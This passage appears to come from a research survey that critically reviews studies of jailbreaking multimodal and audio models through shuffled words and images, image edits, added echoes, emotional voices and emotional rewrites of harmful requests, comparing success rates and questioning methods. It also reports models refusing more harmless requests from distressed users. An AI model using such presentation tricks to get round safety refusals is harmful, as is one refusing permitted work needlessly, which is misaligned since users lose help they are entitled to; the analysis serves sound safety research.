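| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.1 → 71.3 | 4.0 → 65.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 33.0 → 68.6 | 10.3 → 82.7 |

These gains are much larger than the few points that restyling added in the visual-style study. VLGuard, which had extra safety training on images, remained the most resistant of the four open models, but the attack success rate against it on MM-SafetyBench more than quadrupled.

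In both sets of tests the researchers shuffled the picture but not the lettering in it, so the key phrase stayed readable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on HADES, possibly for a related reason. Zhao and colleagues guess that the typed text in HADES contains blunt words such as "violence", which a separate filter could catch in any order.

### How much came from choosing among shuffles

The study measured how much the extra tries added on GPT-4o, using the requests about illegal activity without lettering:

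| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unshuffled | 13.4% |
| One random shuffle of words and picture | 28.9% |
| Up to ten shuffles, picture only | 35.1% |
| Up to ten shuffles, words only | 67.0% |
| Up to ten shuffles, words and picture | 80.4% |
| Up to twenty shuffles, words and picture | 81.4% |

Only the top two rows are directly comparable. The percentages are consistent with 97 requests, so one random shuffle raised the number of successes from 13 to 28. This net gain of 15 exceeds its uncertainty if no more than 56 requests changed outcome, so the effect is likely real. Repeated attempts added the other 52 or so percentage points.

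Repeated tries might have helped the unshuffled request too. If every request had an independent 13.4% chance of success per try, ten tries would give a success rate of 1 − 0.866¹⁰, or 76%, without shuffling. The true figure is surely lower, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse the identical request again. The study has no baseline with repeated unshuffled requests, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 13.4% and 80.4% comes from word order and layout.

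GPT-3.5 both chose the winning shuffle and scored it, and it could be lenient. In one published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for ways to plant malware on company networks, and its reply mostly described the picture's dark room, world maps on screens and shadowy figures. GPT-3.5 gave this reply the maximum score of 5, although it contained no useful help with planting malware. Another reply, three long paragraphs on how extremist groups recruit, did address its request. Human labels on a few hundred replies would show which kind was more common.

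### The re-run on newer models

*Adversarial Style Optimization* used SI-Attack as a base attack, and its results without added styles also serve as a replication of SI-Attack. On MM-SafetyBench, shuffling changed the success rate from 38.99% to 39.31% on Qwen3-VL, from 37.80% to 37.82% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, from 54.26% to 53.49% on GPT-4.1-mini, and from 55.04% to 55.81% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Judging by the percentages, the commercial models were tested on 129 requests, so each of the last two changes would be a single answer. On VLBreakBench, SI-Attack had ten fewer successes out of 139 than IDEATOR on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

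The contrast is greatest for illegal activity. Zhao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, with lettering, correspond to 3 successes out of 97 before shuffling and 90 out of 97 after. In the re-run, successes against Qwen3-VL fell from 2 to 1.

Fewer tries could explain some of this. The number of shuffles per request in the re-run is not reported, and without selection among several shuffles the attack would lose most of its effect. It should still have some effect, since a single shuffle had added 15 points on GPT-4o.

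The words may also have stayed in order. In the paper's formal description, the target model and the judge receive the same text, and it would be hard for a judge to assess an answer to a scrambled request. The notation is general, though, and may not describe this particular attack. If the researchers shuffled only the images, a small effect would be much less surprising, because shuffling the words accounted for most of the original attack's effect.

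The judges also differed in more than strictness. On requests for financial advice, GPT-3.5 counted the unshuffled attack as successful 5% to 13% of the time on each of the eight original models, while HarmBench counted it as successful 88.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL. Different categories therefore contribute to the overall averages in the two studies, and success rates in some categories had little room to rise in the re-run. HarmBench's rules also exclude vague answers and require code when the request involves programming, so the malware reply above would probably not have counted as a success.

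A stricter judge can't easily explain the whole difference, since it would have to reject nearly all of GPT-4o's 90 successes on illegal activity. The newer models may be better at refusing scrambled requests, perhaps because developers had added such requests to their safety training. Rescoring the original replies with HarmBench, then running the full ten-try attack on Qwen3-VL, would largely separate these explanations. For now, shuffle inconsistency is best treated as a finding about models from 2024 and earlier, and the evidence for its single-try effect comes from 97 requests to one model.

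### Simple edits to pictures and speech

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested edits that anyone could make with ordinary software. They started with 190 requests: 60 on general harms, 100 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and 30 on child sexual exploitation. Converting these into picture and sound formats produced the paper's 1,900 prompts, so each test of one edit on one model used at most 100 requests. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

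The image-based attacks all moved words from the typed prompt into images. FigStep displayed the request as text in an image, FigStep-Pro also split its key words across several small images, and a masking method moved only the most harmful phrase. On CBRN requests, FigStep succeeded 75% of the time against the Llama 4 models and FigStep-Pro up to 89%, while plain text rarely worked. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were far more resistant, with peak success rates of 17% to 24%.

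For sound, a speech synthesiser read each request aloud, and the researchers then added an echo or changed the recording's pitch, speed or volume. Another version combined several changes with background noise. They tested the recordings on GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

### Which of these changes are style

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, put shuffling, collage and style transfer in one class of "out-of-distribution" attacks, meaning that they present inputs unlike those in safety training. That grouping follows a theory of why the attacks work. The description test, which asks whether a person would describe both versions the same way, divides them differently:

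| Change | Style? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling words | No | Order is part of what a sentence asks |
| Shuffling a picture's four blocks | Borderline | The same things appear, but their positions change |
| Greyscale, inverted tones, mild blur | Yes | The same things look different |
| Mirror image | Usually | Lettering and left-right directions are exceptions |
| Covering part of a picture | No | Something depicted disappears |
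| Synonyms, extra punctuation | Mostly | The request survives if the synonyms are close |
| Random added, deleted or replaced words | No | The request itself may change |
| Moving words into a picture | No | Harmful content changes modality |
| Reading a text aloud | No | Harmful content changes modality |
| Echo, pitch, speed, volume | Yes | The same words sound different |
| Combined sound edits with noise | Yes, if clear | Listeners must still hear every word |

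The two verdicts on changes of modality follow the usual classification in the literature rather than the description test. An echo counts as style for the same reason that lighting does in a photograph, although it belongs to the recording rather than the speaker. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates "shallow signal-level perturbations" from the expressive variation of human speech.

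By this classification, the large effects of shuffled words and of FigStep-Pro are not evidence about style. Zhao and colleagues tested the table's cleaner edits to pictures, comparing shuffling with greyscale, inverted tones, blur, mirroring and masking. Every edit raised the average harm score, but shuffling raised it most. They suggest that the less effective edits either destroyed too much meaning or changed the input too little to affect refusal. The greyscale result fits the later finding that black and white was the most effective style for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini. However, if the scores for these edits also came from the best of three tries, some of the rise would have appeared without any edit.

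### The effect of an echo

The strongest evidence that presentation alone affects refusal comes from audio. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 25% of the CBRN requests in plain synthetic speech and 74% when the same speech had an echo. With 100 requests, that is a net increase of 49 harmful answers, and the uncertainty would be only 20 even if all 100 outcomes had changed. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 75% with the echo, and Kumar and colleagues report similarly high rates for changes in pitch and volume.

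Unlike the visual-style experiments, this one began with requests that the model mostly refused, and it varied only the sound. Some of the requests may have been mild jailbreaks even before being read aloud, because the system that generated the CBRN set writes in nine formats, including role-play and fiction.

*Beyond Text* highlights a wider gap, between 0% for GPT-4o in text and 74% in audio. But the audio result uses speech with an added echo and a different version of GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the echo. The right baseline for that is the 25% for plain speech.

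The paper is careless in places, so an independent replication would be desirable. It claims success rates above 70% on CBRN requests "across all models", but its own results peak at 17% to 24% for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V. It also describes Llama 4 as robust to audio attacks and Gemini as somewhat resistant to visual ones, but it lists no audio test of Llama 4 and no image test of Gemini. The paper reports no human check of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

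The effect also depended heavily on the subject and the model. On general harmful requests, most of the sound edits succeeded less than 10% of the time. On the child-exploitation requests, changing the speed succeeded 19 times in 30 (63.3%) against Gemini-2.5-Pro, but less than 25% of the time against the other two models. An echo therefore doesn't stop models from refusing every kind of harmful request. CBRN requests may be more sensitive because many resemble ordinary science questions, so a model would be close to answering them before any edit. Adding the same echo to harmless chemistry questions that a model wrongly refuses would test this explanation, since those refusals should also drop if it is correct.

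## Speaking style in audio models

A spoken request can vary in the speaker's manner as well as through edits to the recording, such as an echo. *StyleBreak* (Li et al., AAAI 2026) tested whether the speaker's emotion, age and gender affect refusal in audio models, which are language models that take speech as input. Most audio models resemble the multimodal models described earlier, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder.

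Speech allows a cleaner test of style than text does. It is hard to make a typed request sound angry without changing its words, and changing the words may slightly change the request. A speaker can say the same words in an angry voice, and speech-recognition software can check that they are still intelligible.

### What StyleBreak varied

Li and colleagues varied the emotional wording, the emotional tone of voice, and the speaker's apparent age and gender. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the requests to express an emotion, and the speech synthesiser CosyVoice 2 to read them aloud. Seven emotions (including neutral), five age groups and two genders gave 70 possible combinations.

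The change in wording is the least controlled of these changes. In the published examples, GPT-4 made a blunt question long, hesitant and polite as well as emotional. The tests of tone, age and gender kept the original words, but the synthesiser imitated a reference clip for each voice. Clips with different emotions probably came from different speakers, so the tests of tone may also have changed the speaker.

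Li and colleagues tested four open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox. From AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, they used 200 to study each factor alone and another 50 to test the full attack. They used a small classifier to check whether each response answered the request. When the requests were in plain synthetic speech, the attack success rate was 10% for Qwen2-Audio, 4% for MERaLiON and Ultravox, and 0% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

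### Each factor alone

Emotional tone raised the success rate by 9.1% on average. Ultravox was the most sensitive, with a success rate 4.6 to 6.8 times that for the original speech. Emotional wording was better at preventing outright refusals, and it raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni from 0% to an average of 9.1%.

Elderly voices had a success rate 13.3% higher than children's voices on average, and men's voices 8.3% higher than women's. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If they are relative, a 13.3% increase on a rate of 10% would be only 1.3 points.

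Li and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to low-pitched voices. But they didn't vary pitch separately, and synthetic children's voices may be harder to understand, which would also lower the success rate.

### The full attack

For the full attack, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose an emotion, age and gender for each request, and they allowed three tries. They trained it on the 200 requests and tested it on the other 50, which avoids the inflation that comes from choosing and scoring a style on the same requests. Success rates, in per cent, were:

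| Version | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional wording | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Emotional wording, random voice styles | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| Emotional wording, chosen voice styles | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 |

Each step added 7 to 8 points on average, but the gains varied widely by model. Random voice styles added 14.6 points on MERaLiON and only 1.9 on Qwen2-Audio, where choosing the style mattered much more. The table has no row for chosen voice styles with the original wording, which would have been the best test of voice alone.

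Li and colleagues also repeated the plain spoken requests as a baseline, which the visual-style and shuffling studies did not do. They report that repetition alone didn't initially raise the success rate, so the extra tries are less likely to explain the gains. But several different neutral voices would have been a fairer baseline than the same recording sent again.

The size of the voice effect depends heavily on how harm is measured. The appendix of the extended version gives two further measures. Moving from emotional wording to random voice styles raised the rate of policy violations by an average of only 1.7 points, and this rate fell on Ultravox. The same change raised the share of responses with a high harm score by an average of 13 points. Li and colleagues note that Ultravox often agreed to help without giving explicitly harmful content.

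The rows of the table may not be directly comparable either. The plain-speech rates are consistent with a set of 50 requests, but most of the detailed rates for the full attack match whole numbers out of 302. And if Ultravox's plain-speech rate was also 4% in the single-factor tests, emotional tone alone would have reached 18% to 27%, more than the full attack achieved.

The full attack also beat plain speech with a second synthesiser, succeeding 10% to 23% of the time compared with 0% to 4%. When Li and colleagues used the styles learned on Qwen2-Audio against GPT-4o, the styles raised the success rates of plain speech and three existing attacks by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points.

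### Two studies with identical words

Two independent studies varied emotion while keeping the words and the voice the same, and their results on the same model were very different.

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, began with 100 harmful requests and removed five, three of them because speech recognition didn't reproduce the text accurately enough. One synthetic voice read each remaining request in five ways, and a second voice gave a commanding version. They report these results for Qwen2-Audio, with one try per recording:

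| Delivery | Harmful answers, of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panic | 38 |
| Anger | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding (second voice) | 29 |
| Whisper | 28 |

Changing the speaking style from neutral to panicked produced 34 more harmful answers. The uncertainty would be about 19 even if all 95 requests had changed outcome, so chance can't explain the difference. Three automatic judges voted on each response, and their verdicts agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200.

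The five deliveries in the first voice together succeeded on 40 requests, only two more than panic alone, so at least 26 of the 28 requests that worked in a whisper must also have worked in panic. The emotion may not matter much, because speaking fast or whispering worked on largely the same requests. A simpler explanation is that Qwen2-Audio reliably refuses these requests only when they are spoken in an ordinary voice.

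Qian and Li also compared emotional wording in a flat voice, which drew 11 harmful answers, with the original wording in an emotional voice, which drew 44. The 44 equals the total for all six deliveries combined, so it may include more tries, but a panicked delivery alone drew 38 with one try. By contrast, *StyleBreak* reports that emotional wording added more than random voice styles did for this model. Qian and Li's own version of StyleBreak succeeded on 27 of 95 requests (28.4%) with six tries, close to the original 30.5% with three.

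GPT-4o was more resistant. The six deliveries together succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%), compared with about 2% for a single neutral recording. In a small test with human speakers, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 25 of 60 panicked recordings, but the paper does not report a rate for the same people speaking neutrally.

The other study found much smaller effects. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, recorded all 520 AdvBench requests neutrally and in five emotions at three strengths, for 8,320 recordings in total. At least three people had to agree on the emotion and strength of each emotional recording before it was accepted. GPT-4o judged the answers of ten models, including these six:

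| Model | Neutral | Least effective emotion | Most effective emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 0.1% (anger) | 0.4% (sadness) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% (anger) | 2.8% (sadness) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1% | 2.8% (anger) | 4.8% (disgust) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3% | 3.1% (sadness) | 8.0% (anger) |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2% | 21.7% (fear) | 32.2% (happiness) |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9% | 70.8% (anger) | 81.0% (disgust) |

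The most effective emotion varied by model, and SALMONN 7B gave more harmful answers to neutral speech than to speech with any emotion. The clearest increase was on MiniCPM-o 2.6, where strong anger reached 16.9% but mild and medium anger stayed below 4%. Feng and colleagues say medium-strength emotion is often the most dangerous, but this was true of only five of the ten models, and they tested different strengths only for each model's most effective emotion.

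Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to angry speech 36.8% of the time in one study and 1.2% in the other. The rates for neutral speech were 4.2% and 1.5%. A stricter judge or more blatant requests would not easily explain the gap for angry speech, because they should have affected neutral speech as well.

The recordings, or how the researchers presented them, are a likelier cause. Qian and Li used a different synthesiser, which may have made its emotional speech sound stranger to the model. Feng and colleagues accompanied each recording with a typed instruction to respond to it, and the typed text may have made refusal more likely. The synthesiser can't be the only cause, because *StyleBreak* used the same one as Feng and colleagues and reported larger effects. Feng and colleagues have released their recordings, so running them through Qian and Li's setup would be a good first check.

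### Voice styles added to a fictional story

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested vocal delivery both on plain harmful requests and on top of an existing jailbreak. With plain requests, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the 300 requests the paper lists for this benchmark, that would be about two extra answers from GPT-4o Realtime and four from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper describes this as an increase of up to 30%, but the absolute effect is tiny.

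The base attack, DeepInception, wraps a request in layers of fiction. Averaged over three sets of requests, it succeeded 48.1% of the time on GPT-4o Realtime in a neutral voice and 53.6% to 56.7% of the time in five persuasive styles. Style made little difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the attack succeeded 87.3% of the time in the neutral voice and 84.8% to 89.3% in the persuasive styles.

The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 61.5% to about 75%, but it may have little to do with refusal. Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of this model's failed responses to spoken attacks were real refusals. Most of the others stopped early or repeated themselves, so a different voice could have raised the success rate just by making these faults less common.

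The paper's separate comparison of neutral and "authoritative" speech overstates the gain from the authoritative style. Its authoritative figures match the best of the five styles in the full results. For AdvBench on GPT-4o Realtime, the comparison lists 57.9%, but the authoritative style reached 53.7%. Authoritative delivery also helped in a test with human recordings, but it gained only two successes out of 20 on each model.

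### Accent and speaker identity

Accent is harder to assess because studies often vary it together with language. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that German requests succeeded 12.3% of the time in audio and 3.9% in text. English requests succeeded 2.0% of the time in audio and 2.4% in text, so speech alone gave no advantage in English. According to a 2026 survey by Feng, Liang and colleagues, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, the 2025 study also found that synthetic non-native accents worked better than native ones.

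In those experiments, ten open models answered 7.1% of harmful requests in plain speech. The rate rose to 45.8% when an attacker could try 20 versions that varied in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. With 20 versions that used sound edits instead, such as noise and changes of pitch, the rate reached only 22.3%, so the number of tries probably doesn't account for the whole increase. But translation replaces every word of a request, and the 45.8% figure doesn't separate its effect from that of the voice.

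The survey cites only *StyleBreak* for the effects of age and gender, so those findings still need independent confirmation.

Recent commercial voice systems may be less sensitive to delivery than these results suggest. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. All four ended an emergency callback as routine when a crying caller said that nothing was wrong, and they almost always approved a bank transfer from a frightened caller. Three of the four could recognise the emotion when asked directly. They were worse at recognising age, and GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age for older voices reading a child's lines.

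Bartelds and colleagues didn't test harmful requests. If refusal also depends mainly on the words, a frightened voice should make little difference to these systems. But if the sound is unlike anything in the safety training, the voice could weaken refusal without influencing ordinary decisions. Repeating Qian and Li's experiment on these systems would show which happens.

### What speech can tell us about images

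The visual-style experiments didn't test whether a change in an image's appearance could by itself weaken refusal. Qian and Li's results and the echo results make that effect more plausible, especially since many audio models are built much like image models.

These results give little indication of how large the effect would be for images. A voice carries the entire spoken request, while an image attack often leaves part of the request in typed text, which restyling the image doesn't change. The speech studies' results for angry speech to one model also differ by a factor of about 30, so it would be unwise to use any of them to predict the effect of a charcoal drawing. A speaker's age and gender have no obvious visual equivalent.

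Changing the lettering of a written request is the closest visual match to changing the voice of a spoken one. An experiment could show a model the same harmful request in plain type, neat handwriting and ornate script, keeping the words identical as the speech experiments did.

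## Emotional tone in written requests

Emotion is harder to isolate in a written request than in a voice because it has to come from the words. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) reports that emotional wording raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points. That figure seems to count a request as successful if any of eleven tones worked, and the effect of a single tone is far smaller.

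### Templates and rewrites

Panda and Rai took 512 harmful requests from three public sets: 156 from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench. They wrote each request in eleven tones and sent every version, as text only, to 16 models. These ranged from the small Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-3.3-70B and the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.

Each tone came in two forms, templates and rewrites. The templates put fixed sentences expressing the tone before and after the unchanged request. For the rewrites, GPT-4.1 rephrased the whole request in that tone, with instructions to keep its meaning. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers.

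Averaging the paper's results over the 16 models gives these success rates:

| Requests | Original wording | Templates | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 19.8% | 28.8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 45.4% | 48.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% |

On Llama-3.2-3B, rewriting the requests raised the jailbreak success rate on HarmBench from 7.0% to 64.5%, and templates raised it to 62.0%. Rewrites also raised the rate from 9.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini and from 14.0% to 28.5% on Grok 4.

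On rewritten HarmBench requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers 74.0% of the time and the largest 7.0%, so the abstract's claim that the weakness is "scaling-resistant" isn't true of this family. Llama-3.3-70B supports the claim better, since its rate of 63.0% is close to that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

### Any of eleven tones

The paper's results for separate tones look very different. The last column counts only the cases where the original wording had failed:

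| Tone | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench | HarmBench, new successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 6.9% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 9.7% |
| Compassionate | 6.7% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Polite | 4.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Desperate | 4.0% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Angry | 3.9% | 10.7% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
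| Threatening | 3.2% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Scolding | 2.6% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The eleven tones average 7.4% on HarmBench, and the highest reaches 13.8%, so the 36.1% for rewrites can't be an average over tones. Panda and Rai don't explain how they combined the tones in either the main text or the appendix. The only hint is a remark that "at least one linguistic style" can succeed where the original phrasing fails.

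All 32 HarmBench rates for templates and rewrites are multiples of 0.5%, or one request in 200. Averages over 2,200 toned requests would rarely be such round numbers. Each of the 200 requests therefore seems to count once, most likely as a success if any tone worked. Choosing the best tone for each model would also give multiples of 0.5%, but no tone averages more than 13.8%, so the best tone would have to differ widely between models.

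Repeated tries can easily produce a gap this large. If each tone had an independent 7.4% chance of success, at least one of eleven would work 57% of the time. The reported 36.1% is lower, presumably because many requests fail in every tone. If no request succeeded in more than one tone, Llama-3.2-3B would reach 64.5% with an average success rate of only 5.9% per tone, which is below the 7.0% for the original wording. The headline result is therefore compatible with a typical tone having no effect on that model.

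### Gains and losses from one tone

A single tone still seems to have some effect. On HarmBench, the curious tone beat the original wording by 3.4 points, the fearful tone by 2.8 and the compassionate tone by 1.8. Each gained about 2 points on MultiJail. These comparisons assume that both tables cover the same models and requests, and the paper doesn't say whether the tone table uses templates, rewrites or both.

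The net gains are small, but many individual results changed in both directions. In 9.0% of 3,200 answers (200 requests to each of 16 models), the curious tone succeeded where the original wording had failed, and in 5.6% it failed where the original had succeeded. The net gain is about 109 successes, with an uncertainty of about 43. The true uncertainty is larger because the same requests went to every model, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

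The other eight tones did worse than the original wording on HarmBench. Threatening the model lowered the success rate from 10.4% to 2.8%, and scolding it had much the same effect. On JailbreakHub, all eleven tones did about 20 points worse than the original wording.

Panda and Rai's study lacks a baseline of eleven neutral paraphrases of each request. Resending the original request eleven times would be a poor substitute, because they set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so the answers would vary little. If neutral paraphrases also succeeded on a third of the HarmBench requests, most of the reported effect would come from rephrasing rather than emotion.

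### How well the judge worked

Panda and Rai compared GPT-4.1's harm labels with those of two people on 400 answers from GPT-4o mini and Command R+. The two people agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94 out of a possible 1). GPT-4.1 matched their final labels on 92.5% of the answers, missed harm in 6.0% and wrongly labeled 1.5% as harmful.

This is less accurate than it sounds, because most of the answers were harmless. The two models' success rates imply that GPT-4.1 flagged 69 of the 400 answers. If 6 of those were false alarms and it missed 24 harmful answers, there were 87 harmful answers in total, and it missed 28% of them. Its false-alarm rate on harmless answers would be 1.9%, but a request with eleven independent chances of that error would get at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The actual share of requests with a false alarm must be much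 smaller on a model such as Qwen2.5-72B, where only 7.0% of HarmBench requests counted as successes with rewrites, but it could be substantial on weaker models.

All 400 answers responded to requests in their original wording. Nobody checked the judge on answers to requests written in a frightened or flattering tone, although Eiras and colleagues had found that another judge's errors changed greatly with the style of the answer.

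The standard for harm was also low. One request asked for a persuasive article on the link between immigration and crime. The model's article described Mexican immigrants as less likely than native-born Americans to commit crimes, which was arguably a responsible answer, but both GPT-4.1 and the human annotators rated it unethical.

### Whether tone left the content intact

Panda and Rai report no human check that the rewrites kept the meaning of the requests, and some may not have. GPT-4.1 worked from an example that showed one request in every tone. The curious, fearful, compassionate and sad versions turn the request into a hypothetical, while the other seven ask directly. Those four tones were also the most effective on HarmBench.

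To take a harmless example, "I'm nervous, but how do I take the front wheel off?" adds an emotion to a question about a bicycle. "I'm nervous, but what if someone wanted to take a front wheel off?" also changes who wants to do it and whether anyone really does. Many people would describe the second question differently, so by the description test it is no longer purely a change of style. If GPT-4.1 followed its example on other requests, the gentler tones may have succeeded as much because of the hypothetical as because of the emotion.

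The templates avoid this problem because they leave the request untouched, but some add factual claims. In the desperate template, the user says they have nowhere else to turn, and in the threatening one, the user says they will switch to another model. A plea such as "please, I'm begging you" is tone, but "nobody else will help me" is a factual claim, so it is closer to framing, as a stated reason would be.

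Pleading doesn't seem especially persuasive. The desperate tone succeeded only 4.7% of the time on HarmBench, less than half the rate for the original wording. The templates hold the request constant, so separate results for each tone would be the best available measure of its effect, but the paper doesn't report them. Its examples of successful attacks don't help either, because even those labelled as rewrites use template wording.

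### Neutral rewriting as a defence

Panda and Rai propose a defence in which a second model, again GPT-4.1, rewrites each request in neutral language before passing it to the target model. The target would receive "How do I take the front wheel off?" whether the user had been frightened, flattering or rude.

Across the 16 models, success rates after neutral rewriting averaged 7.6% on MultiJail, 5.7% on JailbreakHub and 11.0% on HarmBench. These are far below the rates for the emotional rewrites, and Panda and Rai regard the drop as causal evidence that style itself drives much of the jailbreak success.

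JailbreakHub is the clearest evidence that neutral rewriting removes more than the added emotion. On Llama-3.1-8B, 49.4% of its requests succeeded in their original wording, 60.9% in emotional rewrites and 7.0% after neutral rewriting. Removing only the added emotion should have returned the rate to roughly 49%. The rate fell below the original on all 16 models, so the rewriting must also have removed something that had helped the original requests succeed.

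The likely explanation is that many of these requests already contained a jailbreak. JailbreakHub comes from research on jailbreak prompts that people use in the wild, and GPT-4.1 was told to use short, natural phrasing. Condensing an elaborate jailbreak into one short question would remove most of what made it work. This would also explain why single tones did so badly on JailbreakHub, since GPT-4.1 was also told to be brief when it wrote the emotional versions.

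On the other two sets, neutral rewriting brought the average success rate back to about the level of the original wording. Neutral versions succeeded more often than the originals on 12 of the 16 models for MultiJail and 11 for HarmBench. The drop from the emotional versions could come from removing the tone or from making fewer tries, because the paper doesn't report whether each neutral request was tried once or eleven times. If it was tried once, the fall from 36.1% to 11.0% on HarmBench could happen even if neutral rewriting had no effect, since a single emotional version succeeded only 7.4% of the time on average.

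A rewriter can also preserve or strengthen a request's false justification. The instructions for neutral rewriting include a sample request in which the user claims to need insulting replies because of an invented medical condition. The neutral version removes the user's worried tone but keeps the condition and adds an explanation of why it makes insults acceptable. A model that imitated this example would leave many framing attacks intact.

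The defence is still valuable if it strips jailbreaks out of JailbreakHub requests, whatever the reason. But it adds a call to another model for every request, and Panda and Rai tested it only on harmful requests, so its drawbacks for ordinary users are unknown. Someone who writes in a panic about a swallowed battery, for example, needs a reply that takes the panic into account. Panda and Rai also acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, for instance by writing requests whose excuse survives the rewriting.

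### Distress with the request held constant

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on two text-only models. They kept each request identical and put a calm or distressed statement about the user's feelings before it. They used 48 pairs of statements, with the calm and distressed versions in each pair matched for length and structure. A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher in distress on a five-point scale, and found no change in aim or harmfulness in a sample of 64 complete pairs.

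| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, calm → distressed | Qwen3-8B, calm → distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.2% → 21.4% | 6.3% → 22.9% |

Expressing distress didn't make either model answer more harmful requests, but it made both refuse more harmless ones. In one published case, Qwen3-8B wrote a short story about a heroin user for a calm user, but refused the same request from an anxious user and suggested professional help. The model treated the anxiety as information about the user, which isn't absurd, and the case shows that even a separate sentence about feelings can change how a model interprets the situation.

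The result rules out a large jailbreak effect from this kind of distress on these models, but not a small one. The percentages suggest about 128 harmful requests per model, and zero successes in 128 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The 2.8-point gain from Panda and Rai's fearful tone isn't much larger than that. The one model in both studies is Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven emotional rewrites had raised its success rate on HarmBench from 2.5% to 19.5%, while one carefully matched opening produced no successes. Fewer tries probably explain part of the difference, and leaving the request itself unchanged may explain some of the rest.

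Other evidence suggests that emotion can reduce refusals. Miao and colleagues cite a 2026 study, FreakOut-LLM, as showing that stressful material placed before a harmful request can increase compliance. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly altered models' internal activity and found that raising "arousal", or emotional intensity, cut refusals of HarmBench requests from 87% to as little as 5%. They tested both models used by Miao and colleagues, whose distressed openings, meant to convey high arousal, instead increased refusals of harmless requests. The effect of altering a model's internal activity evidently doesn't predict how the model will respond to an upset user's message.

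### Emotional requests with pictures

No 2026 study appears to have repeated Panda and Rai's experiment on multimodal models. The nearest test, *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (Xun, Jia and colleagues, 2025), used image and text pairs from MM-SafetyBench to study multimodal reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

Xun and colleagues first gave each harmful question an acceptable-sounding reason, then had another model rewrite the result in either a childishly sweet or an irritable tone. The version with only the reason is therefore a control for tone. On Keye-VL-8B, an open model, this control succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the sweet tone and 94.4% for the irritable one. They used only one version of each request per tone, so the gains of 32 and 38 points don't come from counting the best of many tries.

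The effect was far less consistent on other models. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 5, and subtracting the average scores shows how much each step of the attack added:

| Model | Score for direct question | Added by the reason | Further change, sweet tone | Further change, irritable tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-VL-8B | 1.41 | +1.24 | +1.47 | +1.99 |
| Karakuri-32B | 1.45 | +1.14 | +1.48 | +2.02 |
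| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.13 | +1.36 | +1.06 | +0.68 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.58 | +2.13 | −0.45 | +0.08 |

On GLM-4.1V-9B, the reason did nearly all the work, and the sweet tone made the answers less harmful than the reason alone.

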